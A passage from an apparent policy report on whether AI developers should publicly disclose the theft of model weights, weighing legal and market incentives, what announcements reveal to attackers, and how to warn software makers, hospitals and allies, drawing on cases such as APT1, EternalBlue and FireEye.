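Amir and colleagues used Dye's model to estimate how likely investors must think it is that a company is already hiding something before the company will disclose. Their estimate was about 40 percent, assuming that the losses companies disclose are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss they would be willing to reveal. Without that assumption, the figure is at least 20 percent. D/L is also 20 percent, but this is a coincidence, because D/L is compared with the chance that someone exposes the theft, which Dye's model leaves out.

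Dye's model fits AI developers well, because outsiders rarely know whether a developer has detected a theft. Direct questions, like those from members of Congress, can reduce that uncertainty. A developer could also state every quarter whether it had detected any theft of its weights, and investors would notice if the statements stopped. The developer could then no longer conceal a theft by staying silent, which is a good reason for outsiders to ask for such statements and for some developers to resist them.

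### Lawsuits

Investors are likely to sue after any large fall in the share price. Amir and colleagues note that lawsuits follow almost every data breach, whether the company or someone else revealed it. A developer that discloses a theft is therefore likely to face a lawsuit that it would have avoided if the theft had stayed hidden.

Winning a suit is harder than filing one, because investors usually have to show that the company misled them about its security and that the truth cost them money. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, plaintiffs have struggled to prove measurable harm when the shares soon recovered, but evidence of longer declines will probably help them. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle with its investors after the hack described earlier, but a Delaware court dismissed a separate suit against its directors because poor oversight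 of security did not amount to bad faith.

The longer a developer stays silent about a theft, the more time its executives have to trade shares before the news becomes public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in the period before outsiders revealed attacks that companies had not disclosed. If an executive sold shares after the developer discovered a theft but before it was exposed, investors would have a much stronger case, and prosecutors might have one too.

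Customers would have trouble suing over the theft alone, because they would have to show that it harmed them. Someone injured in an attack that used the stolen model could easily show harm, but would also have to prove that the developer's poor security caused it, even though a thief and an attacker had each committed crimes in between. No court appears to have decided such a case. A developer that had known of the theft for months and warned nobody would be an unsympathetic defendant, so its liability could be enormous if the thief used the model to kill people.

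### Insurers, regulators and government customers

Cyber insurance policies usually require prompt notice of an incident, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the notice comes late. The developer can give this notice in confidence, so the requirement is not necessarily a reason to tell the public. The developer may also have to describe past incidents when it renews the policy, and a false answer could let the insurer cancel the coverage. Insurance would help pay for lawyers and investigators, but standard policies generally don't cover the lost value of a company's own intellectual property.

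A public announcement would probably lead regulators to ask how the thief got in and what the developer had previously said about its security. Government customers might suspend their use of its models until they had answers. For a developer with large defense contracts, a suspension could cost more than any fine. But if the developer hid the theft from a government customer whose contract required certain protections or prompt reporting, the government could sue for fraud and recover three times its losses.

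Being open with regulators can reduce some penalties. When European privacy regulators set a fine, they must consider whether the company reported the violation itself and how well it cooperated. A developer cannot be sure in advance how large the reduction will be, so it would be hard to include in D. The reduction also comes mostly from telling the regulator early, which does not require a public statement.

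### Do the weights remain a trade secret?

Announcing a theft does not end the legal protection of the weights. US law protects information as a trade secret if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not generally know it. A statement that someone copied the weights doesn't reveal them. As Searle and Vivian point out, the thief may also keep the secret, to be the only other company using it. The developer is much more likely to lose protection if the thief posts the weights online and they stay there.

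What the developer says about its security could matter in court. In *United States v. Jin*, a case about documents stolen from Motorola, an appeals court treated the company's elaborate precautions as evidence that the information was valuable, according to Crowell & Moring's *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute*. If a developer announces a theft and admits to careless security, the thief's lawyers can argue that it never took reasonable measures to protect the model.

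A developer that stays silent about a theft can lose its right to sue. Federal law gives the owner of a trade secret three years to bring a civil case, counted from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A developer that found a theft in March 2027 and waited until April 2030 to sue would probably be too late. A developer that sued in time could ask the court to seal technical details, but the lawsuit itself would usually become public.

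Publicity also helps the developer's legal case against people who get the model from the thief. A company that buys or hosts a stolen copy is generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the copy was stolen. The company can hardly claim ignorance after a public announcement that identifies the model.

Reporting the theft to the police may get the developer some money. Courts must order people convicted of trade-secret theft to compensate the victim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. The developer could collect from a wealthy rival with American assets, but it would get almost nothing from an intelligence officer in another country.

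Companies have other reasons to avoid the courts. Searle and Vivian list embarrassment, loss of goodwill and fear of harming business relationships abroad. A trial could also reveal more of the secret. Those concerns apply to a developer that sells in, or buys parts from, the country it would accuse, but they are weaker if it announces the theft without naming anyone.

### Private costs and social costs

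All of these figures measure what disclosure costs the developer, which can be very different from what it costs society. When shares fall after an announcement, part of the fall reflects damage that the theft had already done. Without the announcement, buyers would have overpaid for the shares. If customers move to another developer, that developer gains part of what the first one loses.

The developer also has little financial reason to consider how a warning would benefit others. Suppose disclosure would cost it $2 billion, while staying silent carries a 10 percent chance of exposure, which would cost it $10 billion. Silence then has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is $1 billion less than disclosure. If an early warning would have prevented $3 billion in damage to others, silence would be the worse choice for society, even though it saves the company money.

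Disclosure can also hurt other companies. Kamiya and colleagues found that when a company announced an attack, shares in other companies in its industry fell by an average of 0.37 percent. Some of this decline may be useful if it makes investors demand better security from companies with the same weaknesses. But it also gives rival developers a reason to hope that the victim doesn't disclose the theft.

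The executives who decide whether to disclose may have different interests from the company's. Kamiya and colleagues found that after attacks involving financial data, bonuses shrank as a share of chief executives' pay by about 5 percentage points compared with similar companies. An executive may lose a bonus this year by disclosing a theft, but may have left the company by the time a hidden one comes out. Executives who choose silence may therefore give L much less weight than shareholders would.

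Lawmakers can make disclosure more attractive by lowering D, for example by preventing plaintiffs from using a prompt report as evidence against the company. They can also raise L with larger penalties for concealment, or raise p by protecting whistleblowers. But larger penalties would also give a developer that has already hidden a theft for a year more reason to keep hiding it. A reduced penalty for late but voluntary disclosure would weaken that incentive, though it would also make the first year of silence somewhat less risky.

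## What would disclosure reveal to the thief and to other attackers?

The thief and other hackers will read any public statement about the theft. They could learn from it which weakness let the thief in, that investigators noticed the theft and how, or why investigators suspect a particular culprit. A developer can often publish some of this and hold back the rest.

### What attackers could learn

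The thief already knows which weakness it used, so publishing that detail mainly helps other attackers. If the weakness was in the developer's own systems, the information loses most of its value to them once the developer fixes it, though rivals with similar systems may have the same weakness. If it was in software that thousands of companies use, it stays dangerous until most of them have installed a fix, which can take months.

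News that the theft has been detected is most useful to the thief, but the developer can keep this secret only until it responds in a way the thief will notice, such as by cutting off access. The detection method stays sensitive for longer because it might catch the next thief. If a developer reveals that it noticed unusually heavy outbound traffic, other thieves will know to send files more slowly.

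The evidence used to attribute the theft matters most to whoever sponsored it, especially if the sponsor is a state. If the evidence came from an informant, the state could jail or kill that person, even years later. If it came from access to the state's computers, the state could cut off that access. Evidence from such access becomes less sensitive once the access ends, unless the intelligence agency that collected it still uses the same technique elsewhere.

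### The case for watching before speaking

Investigators may want the thief to believe that nobody has noticed the theft. Intruders often keep several ways into a network, and closing one may alert them before investigators find the others. If investigators watch quietly instead, they can look for the other ways in, see where the files are going and perhaps identify an accomplice on the staff.

The US response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking team that broke into American phone companies, shows how long it can take to remove intruders. The investigation began in the spring of 2024. In December, officials still could not say that the hackers were out, because, as one said, "we still don't know the scope of what they're doing" (Stars and Stripes, 2024). An FBI official explained in CyberScoop's *U.S. government says Salt Typhoon is still in telecom networks* that investigators had to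 learn where the hackers had access to be able to remove them.

The officials blamed part of the delay on publicity. *No Timeline for Evicting Chinese Hackers from US Networks* (Perera, 2024) reports them saying that the hackers were following government statements and news reports and changing their behavior in response, and that they might go dormant to avoid detection. The complaint is plausible, although officials who have failed to remove an intruder have an obvious reason to blame the press, and these officials also said that the hackers had got into each company differently. In the Daily Herald's *China’s cyber sector amplifies Beijing’s hacking of US targets*, current and former officials said that Chinese hackers were fighting harder to stay inside networks after detection.

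The value of watching a thief depends on whether the thief has finished copying the model. Suppose a thief is sending out a two-terabyte model at five gigabytes a day, which would take 400 days. Investigators who notice on day 100 can stop the transfer after a quarter of the file has left, which is probably too little to run the model. Watching for another 30 days would give the thief 7.5 percent more of it. That might be worth accepting to find the thief's other routes in, but with the same delay from day 390, the thief would get the whole model. Investigators also rarely know exactly how much has already left, so they should be quick to cut off an ongoing transfer.

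Once the thief has a full copy, watching the thief can no longer protect the weights. While the developer stays silent, the thief can remove the model's safeguards, use it or pass it on. A public statement would not stop any of that, and it could make some of it happen sooner. A thief who learns of the discovery has good reason to make more copies, hide them and sell the model before buyers become wary. The main drawback of waiting is that everyone else is warned later.

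Watching also works only if the thief does something investigators can observe. A thief who has moved the copy to a state's private computers may never return to the developer's network. Investigators could then follow the copy only if an intelligence agency had access to those computers.

Dutch intelligence had that kind of access to Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, according to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*. In the summer of 2014, hackers from the intelligence agency AIVD got into the group's network in Moscow and a security camera outside its office. They compared pictures of visitors with those of known spies and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service ran the group. When Cozy Bear attacked the US State Department that November, the Dutch told the Americans which servers the group was using, and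 American defenders repeatedly cut off its access to those servers over 24 hours.

The Dutch information was far more useful because the Russians did not know that anyone was watching, but watching them did not always prevent damage. The Russians still used their access to the State Department to get into White House email. The Dutch later watched Russian hackers take thousands of emails and documents from the Democratic Party and alerted the Americans, who took months to understand the warning.

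### How hackers react to exposure

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant accused a Chinese hacking group of stealing data from at least 141 organizations. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) identified the group as a unit of the Chinese military and published more than 3,000 technical clues, such as domain names, that other companies could use to spot it. Mandiant expected publishing the clues to make its own work harder, because many of them would stop working once the group had read them.

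The day after Mandiant published, the group removed tools from victims' networks, cleared out its working folders and installed new backdoors, according to Mandiant's Essner in *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (2014). The group was back to normal activity within 160 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014).

APT1 replaced only the infrastructure that Mandiant had exposed and kept the rest, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). Essner likewise found no change in the clues that Mandiant had held back. This is good evidence that a company can publish some details about an attacker without losing the use of the others. It isn't conclusive, because Mandiant could measure only activity that it still recognized and might have missed new operations that used entirely new tools.

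Mandiant gave two different accounts of how other hackers reacted. According to CRN's *Mandiant*, the company said a few months after the report that other Chinese groups were not directly affected. A year later, Essner said that all the suspected Chinese groups had responded in a coordinated way before returning to normal. If Essner was right, a developer that exposes one state hacking team may alert others working for the same government.

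The longer-term effect is harder to judge. FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, found that intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups declined from mid-2014. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) discusses possible influences, including Chinese military reforms, public exposure and American indictments. The Justice Department had charged five officers from APT1's unit in 2014, as MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* notes. Nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to Mandiant's report. Some of the decline may also be due to hackers getting better at hiding, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected.

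American officials have been more positive about exposing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain lasting access to critical infrastructure. In The Record's *NSA*, an FBI official said publicity had forced the hackers to abandon methods they had been using, and an NSA official said the hackers had to start over. But another NSA official had told The Record in 2024 that the hackers would look for ways around the detection guides the agencies had published.

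Exposure would probably harm a model thief less than it harmed APT1 and Volt Typhoon. Those groups needed to stay inside their victims' networks, so losing tools and servers interrupted their work. A thief with a complete copy of the weights can abandon all of its infrastructure and keep the model. Publishing clues might still protect the next developer the thief targets.

### What an accusation gives away

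In November 2014, hackers destroyed computers at Sony Pictures and released its private files. The US government blamed North Korea within weeks, but many security experts doubted it. The FBI's director, James Comey, responded by releasing a little of the evidence. He explained in *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat* (2015) that the hackers had sometimes been "sloppy" and connected directly from internet addresses that only North Korea used. He kept the rest secret to "show the bad guys as little as possible about the how".

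Less than two weeks later, the New York Times published much of the "how." *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (2015) reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, with help from South Korea and other allies, and had hidden software there to track the hackers. It also reported that evidence from this software had been critical in persuading President Obama to accuse North Korea. Its sources were former American and foreign officials, experts who had learned about the operation, and a leaked NSA document.

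North Korea might have guessed even without the leak. James Lewis, a cyberwarfare expert at a Washington think tank, told the *Times* that the speed and certainty of the accusation suggested "some kind of inside view". A government that waits longer before naming a culprit, or expresses less confidence, reveals less about its sources, but its accusation is easier to dismiss.

What Comey released didn't convince many of the doubters, since hackers can fake their location. But even this limited disclosure may have helped future attackers. Just Security quoted the law professor Jack Goldsmith's warning that attackers who know how investigators identified them can hide better next time, and added that the Sony hackers were less likely to be sloppy in the same way again. Outsiders can't tell whether North Korea later found the NSA's software, so they don't know how much damage the leak did.

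The Dutch operation became public in a similar way. American officials told reporters about help from a "western ally", and in January 2018 *de Volkskrant* identified the ally and described the camera. By then the Dutch had lost their access, which had lasted one to two and a half years. The known harm was to relations between the two countries. Some Dutch officials felt betrayed by the leaks, and their agencies became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. A government that publicizes a model theft using an ally's evidence could lose the ally's help with the next one.

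Once the access was gone, there was less reason to keep the evidence secret. The Moscow Times (2018) asked in a column why the United States had not indicted the Russians, since Cozy Bear must have worked out that someone was watching. But *de Volkskrant* noted that even a new firewall can shut a spy out by accident, so the Russians may not have known about the camera until they read about it. Still, a government should periodically review whether its reasons for withholding evidence apply.

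### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a general form of this problem, in which a state has secret evidence that another state broke international rules. Publishing the evidence can bring what they call an incrimination benefit, such as support for sanctions. It can also have an adaptation cost, because the accused and others learn how the state got the evidence and change their behavior. When both are substantial, the state faces a "disclosure dilemma" and usually stays silent.

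Disclosure can show adversaries what the discloser is able to detect. In the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. Serbian leaders learned from them what outsiders could see, and had the graves dug up and the evidence scattered. Disclosure is sometimes worth the harm to intelligence collection. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles and won wide support, though according to Carnegie and Carson, the CIA's director concluded the next year that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

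Carnegie and Carson see two problems with publishing the conclusion and leaving out the secret details. Other governments often need those details to check the claim or act on it. The accuser also usually has a stake in the outcome, so people have reason to distrust a claim made without evidence. Sharing the details only with close allies avoids both problems, but a state may need to persuade many governments that it would never trust with raw intelligence.

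The dilemma applies much more to naming the thief than to announcing the theft. A developer that says it has lost its weights is admitting something embarrassing, so most people will believe it without seeing the logs. It might exaggerate for political reasons, perhaps to win support for restrictions on foreign rivals, but it has stronger reasons to play the theft down. If it also says that China took the weights, it will have to explain how it knows.

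### Would a trusted body help?

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence in confidence to an international organization that can protect it. The organization would have its own experts check the evidence and would publish only its conclusions. For this to work, states must believe that the organization can keep secrets and is reasonably neutral.

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential evidence. The United States, which had been reluctant to share intelligence, then gave the tribunal information that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) also found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

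The nuclear result deserves some caution because it compares the periods before and after the IAEA's reforms. The end of the Cold War helped make those reforms possible, but it could also have changed how many countries wanted secret nuclear programs. The increase in intelligence sharing supports the proposal more directly than the drop in secret facilities does.

Trusted bodies also leak. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's nuclear program that it had received from officials of a country critical of Iran. Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that the episode showed how carefully the IAEA had to handle allegations based on its members' intelligence. The leak came from a government with an interest in the outcome, so better security at the IAEA might not have prevented it.

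Carnegie and Carson found that leaks of sensitive material were rare at the organizations they studied, but one interviewee expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organization's systems. Carnegie and Carson point out that such a system can still be useful if it keeps everyone else out. It is much less useful to the victim of a model theft, because the thief may be one of those states.

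No international organization appears to have the job of checking claims about stolen models. If governments created one, it would lack an important advantage of the IAEA, which can use a secret tip to decide where to inspect and then publish what its inspectors find. A state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to let inspectors search its data centers. For a model running in private, the new body would have to rely on what governments chose to share, and governments would have good reason to report thefts by rivals and keep quiet about thefts by allies.

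A smaller version would be easier to set up. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outside groups examine its models' behavior and publish their own findings. A developer could likewise show its logs to independent investigators, who would say publicly whether they agreed that someone had copied the weights. The developer wouldn't have to publish the logs, but this wouldn't help with classified evidence unless the investigators had security clearance. People would trust the findings more if the developer couldn't edit them.

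### Cheaper precautions

A developer can remove much of the danger to other companies by getting the flaw fixed before describing it in public. If the flaw is in someone else's software, this means warning the maker in confidence and giving its customers time to install the fix. Waiting can't protect everyone, because skilled attackers can work out roughly where the flaw was from the fix. The developer can still announce the theft without delay by leaving out the flaw, as in the securities filings described earlier.

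The APT1 case suggests that investigators can keep using the technical details they withhold. But withholding details works much less well when investigators accuse someone, as the Sony case showed.

Commercial evidence can sometimes support an accusation without exposing a spy. Mandiant based its APT1 report entirely on unclassified information, mostly gathered while helping victims. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had read classified reports on the subject, called the report "essentially correct", according to Essner. A government that has secretly reached the same conclusion can let a security company make the public case. The company still reveals some of its own methods, as Mandiant did.

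Gathering such evidence can take years, though. In 2010 Mandiant said it could not determine how far the Chinese government was involved in such hacking. Its 2013 case against APT1 drew on seven years of intrusions. A single theft of a model might leave far fewer clues. The NSA has also warned that it is harder to tell who is behind an attack because many hackers now share large networks of hijacked devices, which change so often that published lists go out of date.

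Commercial investigators may see even less of what a thief does with a stolen model. Lee (2026) points out in *Dark models* that Chinese AI companies, unlike American ones, do not report criminal use of their models. After an AI agent broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security company investigating the attack could not tell which model the hackers had used. A thief running stolen weights on its own machines would be at least as hard to observe, so the best evidence of who has the model may come from the intelligence sources that a government least wants to reveal.

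## Who needs a warning, and must it be public?

A developer that keeps a theft secret leaves everyone else unprepared for what the thief might do with the model. Once the thief has trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, they can use it for cyberattacks, fraud or help with weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also give an unrestricted version to many other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a thief lacks the legal, commercial and reputational reasons developers have to use a model safely.

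### What could a warning prevent?

A theft makes misuse more dangerous only if the stolen model is better at something harmful than the many models criminals can already get. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

For some risks, these free models may be nearly as dangerous as a stolen one. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology problems that could matter for weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Stealing the closed model would have added little to that risk.

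The gap can be much wider in hacking. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system. A thief with a copy could probably have found flaws that no free model could.

A warning about a theft helps organizations most against cyberattacks, since they can install overdue updates, disconnect old machines and watch their networks more closely. Against fraud, banks can delay unusual transfers, and companies can call a known number before acting on a request for payment. Weapons are harder to defend against. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly, but a warning would not help ordinary people avoid an engineered virus.

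A warning would also do little if the thief is a government that uses the model to monitor its own citizens or speed up its AI research. Knowing about the stolen model would not let the citizens escape the monitoring or let other developers stop the research.

### The NSA's warning to Microsoft

Nobody has had to issue a warning about a stolen frontier model, but two thefts of hacking tools are well documented. One of the stolen tools was EternalBlue, which the NSA had used for years to break into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published a list of its stolen tools in January 2017. The national security blog emptywheel (2017) calculated that the NSA then had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft before the group published the tools themselves.

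The NSA warned Microsoft once it realized that the Shadow Brokers had the tool, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) dates the warning to around January. Security experts interviewed by Fortune (2017) also said that the NSA had warned Microsoft at least a month before the leak. However, Microsoft told a reporter around the time of the leak that it had not heard from any "individual or organization", which is hard to reconcile with these accounts.

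| Date in 2017 | Event | Days before the WannaCry attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw | 59 |
| March 17 | England's National Health Service (NHS) tells its hospitals to install the patch | 56 |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 28 |
| April 28 | The NHS repeats its alert | 14 |
| May 12 | WannaCry, malicious software that uses EternalBlue, spreads worldwide | 0 |

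Microsoft's customers had 31 days to install the patch before the leak and another 28 before the attack. Schneier thinks the patch prevented "a true disaster". That seems right, because without the patch every Windows computer with the flaw would have been exposed on April 14.

WannaCry still locked more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and related services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

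Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, so the March patch would have protected them. The hospitals had received two alerts, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had acted. The NHS's technology agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. All 88 failed, and the agency had no power to make them fix the problems.

About 5 percent of the NHS's equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. Some of that equipment was inside medical machines such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves. According to The Register, Microsoft had built a fix for Windows XP in February but did not make it generally available until after the attack.

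The secrecy of the NSA's warning may have made the patch look less urgent. In *ETERNALBLUE* (2017), the security researcher Johannes Ullrich noted that Microsoft's March bulletin described the flaws as "not used in exploits" and did not say who had reported them. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) said the company sometimes leaves out a name because the finder asks it to. A hospital administrator reading the bulletin could not have known that thieves already had a working tool.

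If the NSA or Microsoft had announced in March that someone had stolen such a tool, some administrators would probably have patched sooner, but more hackers could also have studied the patch for clues to the flaw. After April 14 the danger was public, and many organizations still did not act in the remaining four weeks. The US Department of Homeland Security had also been running what it called an "aggressive awareness campaign" about the patch since shortly after its release.

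The limited warning worked well for Microsoft, which only needed to know about the flaw to fix it. But neither the warning nor the publicity that followed ensured that Microsoft's customers would install the fix. On the day of the attack, the NHS finally asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired the damage. Anyone who warns hospitals or power companies about a stolen model should ask them for a similar confirmation.

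### FireEye's stolen tools

In late November 2020, the security company FireEye investigated an alert about a second phone registered to receive an employee's login codes. The employee had not registered it. FireEye found that an intruder had stolen the tools it used to imitate hackers when testing customers' defenses.

FireEye announced the theft of its tools on December 8, about two weeks after noticing the intrusion, and blamed an unnamed state. FireEye (2020) said it did not know whether the thief would use the tools or publish them, so it was releasing hundreds of countermeasures, mostly rules that security software could use to recognize the tools. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS counted 311 rules in an early version, which also listed 16 known flaws that the tools exploited.

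Others quickly passed the information on. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), issued the same day, directed organizations to the countermeasures. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* also relayed the news and added advice to update software and require a second login step for remote access. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, added protections based on FireEye's rules to its own products and said that FireEye had gone "beyond what was required".

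FireEye's chief executive told Congress in February 2021 that the company had found no evidence of anyone using the stolen tools (Kevin Mandia, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). This does not prove that the countermeasures worked, because the intruder may have had little reason to use the tools. They relied on known methods and some were already public, so they were of limited value to a capable state. The intruder had also mainly been looking for information about FireEye's government customers.

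After announcing the theft, FireEye kept investigating how the intruder had got in. When it ran out of other leads, it took apart its SolarWinds network-management software and discovered the backdoor behind the hack described earlier. It told SolarWinds on December 12. The next day it published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), with instructions for detecting the backdoor. That same day, the US government ordered federal agencies to respond.

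SolarWinds sent the compromised software to an estimated 18,000 customers, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The hackers then broke into nine US agencies and about 100 companies, CyberScoop reported. Senator Mark Warner said the campaign would have remained undetected if FireEye had not come forward, according to The Record.

Warner's praise is fair, but the December 8 announcement does not seem to have led to the discovery of the backdoor, which FireEye could have found while keeping the theft secret. The public statement on December 13 probably helped more people, because it let thousands of organizations check their own networks. FireEye notified every victim it knew about, but it could not have known about all of them.

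FireEye gave SolarWinds only a day's notice before going public, while Microsoft had about two months to fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The difference makes sense. In early 2017, as far as is known, the Shadow Brokers had not yet released EternalBlue, so publicizing the flaw before the patch was ready would mainly have helped attackers. In December 2020, the hackers were already inside their victims' networks, and every day of secrecy gave them more time to steal information.

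### Why a stolen model is harder to defend against

EternalBlue depended on a flaw that Microsoft could fix with one patch. FireEye's tools were more varied, but the company knew what they were and could write rules to detect each one. A developer whose model is stolen has no comparable set of fixes or detection rules to publish, because the thief can use the model to look for undiscovered flaws and write new attack code each time.

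When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, software makers had yet to fix 99 percent of the flaws the model had found, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the main limit on progress had become verifying, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them.

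Anthropic was giving those partners time to make repairs before attackers had an equally capable model. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April, the thief could have started looking for the same flaws immediately. A software maker that did not know about the theft might have scheduled a repair for the summer, thinking it had months. If warned, it could have fixed the systems most exposed to the internet first, even with the same number of programmers.

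The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that defenders should not rely on attackers having weaker tools, and recommends building systems that stay secure when everyone has capable AI. A company that already does this would gain less from a warning. But most organizations cannot treat every week as an emergency. Many English hospitals, for example, left one patch uninstalled for two months. Such organizations would benefit from knowing when the danger had increased.

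### What should a warning contain?

A bare statement that someone has stolen a model gives its recipients very little to work with. A useful warning would include:

- What the model can do, especially where it is more capable than anything freely available. If it is much better at breaking into industrial equipment but no better at biology, power companies should act and DNA suppliers probably don't need to.
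- How the thief is likely to use it. Criminals are more likely to attempt fraud and extortion, while a state may prefer espionage. The developer can describe the likely uses without naming a suspect.
- Signs that an attack or message came from the model, such as habits in the code it writes.
- Whether the stolen model was an unreleased one. Outsiders can test a released model for themselves, but only the developer knows what an unreleased one can do.

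The signs that an attack used the stolen model would be the least reliable part of the warning. A thief can retrain the model to write differently, and a rival's distilled model may have picked up the same habits. The attacker might also be a paying customer of the developer. A recipient of the warning could send the developer a sample to check against its records. If the developer finds no customer who generated anything like it, a stolen copy becomes more likely.

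Some common methods of marking AI-generated text would not help, because they slightly adjust the choice of words while the model is running, and a thief who runs the weights with other software can skip that step.

The developer can also offer recipients safe access to the stolen tool, which the NSA could not have offered Microsoft's customers. A software maker could use the model on the developer's servers to find flaws in its own products before the thief does. This would be particularly valuable if the stolen model were unreleased.

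Defenders may need fewer restrictions on the models they use. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, the commercial models it tried blocked the work because they could not tell its analysts from attackers, so it used a Chinese model on its own machines instead. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) proposes giving verified defenders access to full-strength tools, with a faster process during major incidents. Ondrejka, the chief technology officer of a company that sells AI software to the military, acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules, but Hugging Face's experience supports the argument. Ondrejka also accepts that intruders could steal a defender's credentials to get the same access.

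### Who could act on it?

Different recipients need different parts of the warning. Another AI developer would first want to know how the thief got into the developer's network, but someone defending a hospital does not need to know that.

| Audience | What it could do | What it most needs to know | Main drawback of telling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | Look for the same intruder and close the same weakness | How the thief got in | They are rivals and could use the news to win customers |
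| Software makers | Search their products for flaws and speed up repairs | What kinds of flaws the model can find | They still depend on customers to install fixes |
| Infrastructure operators | Isolate old equipment and tighten firewalls | Which attacks to expect and what to do first | There are many of them, and some cannot act quickly |
| Allied governments | Warn their own hospitals and companies, and look for the copy | Most of what the developer knows, including any suspect | Their interests may differ, and they may leak |
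| The public | Install updates and check unexpected requests for money | What to do and for how long | The thief and possible buyers will read it too |

Other developers are probably the easiest group to warn, because there are few of them and they already have security staff looking for similar intruders. They may also cooperate despite being commercial rivals, as Palo Alto Networks did with FireEye. But a security company benefits from being seen to help, whereas an AI developer might be more tempted to tell customers that its own models are safer.

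Software makers can protect the most people, because one fix can reach millions of computers. But the makers of widely used free software are often small teams of volunteers. Sending them hundreds of reports at once would do little good unless someone also helped them fix the flaws.

Infrastructure operators can take some precautions without knowing which flaw the thief will use. The National Audit Office found that hospitals could have avoided WannaCry by managing their internet-facing firewalls, even if they had not installed the patch. Such advice is especially useful after a model theft, because nobody can list the attacks in advance.

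WannaCry also shows why a government should consider warning its allies. The Shadow Brokers had taken the tool it used from an American agency, but some of the worst disruption was in English hospitals. Allied intelligence services may also be able to help find a stolen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the classified information about attackers that governments have.

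CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a voluntary program that CISA runs in the United States, through which AI developers can share security information with the government and other companies. Participants can use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that set how widely recipients may share a document. A red document is only for the people who received it, an amber one can also go to others in their organization and its clients, a green one to the wider security community, and a clear one to anyone. A developer could put the details of the intrusion in a red document and the advice to hospitals in a green one. The labels have no legal force of their own, so they work only if recipients respect them.

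### Does the warning have to be public?

The main argument for a public warning is that nobody has a complete list of the people at risk. By June 2026, Anthropic had offered access to Mythos Preview to about 200 organizations, including the 150 announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A private warning to all of them would still have missed organizations like the family doctors' practices that WannaCry hit. A health agency could pass the warning on to thousands of practices, but it could hardly expect them all to keep it secret.

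The earlier calculation about insider leaks also applies to limited warnings. If each recipient independently had, for example, a 1 percent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of it staying secret would be about 95 percent with five recipients and about 13 percent with 200. A developer that plans to warn hundreds of organizations should therefore have a public statement ready, because a leak would give people the frightening part of the warning without the advice.

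Publicity can also bring help from people nobody thought to ask. A security researcher outside the NHS stopped WannaCry by activating a "kill switch" in the software on the evening of the attack. He could do this because the software was spreading across the internet, where anyone could study it. Outside researchers would have much less to study if the thief ran a stolen model in private, though they might still recognize its use in an attack.

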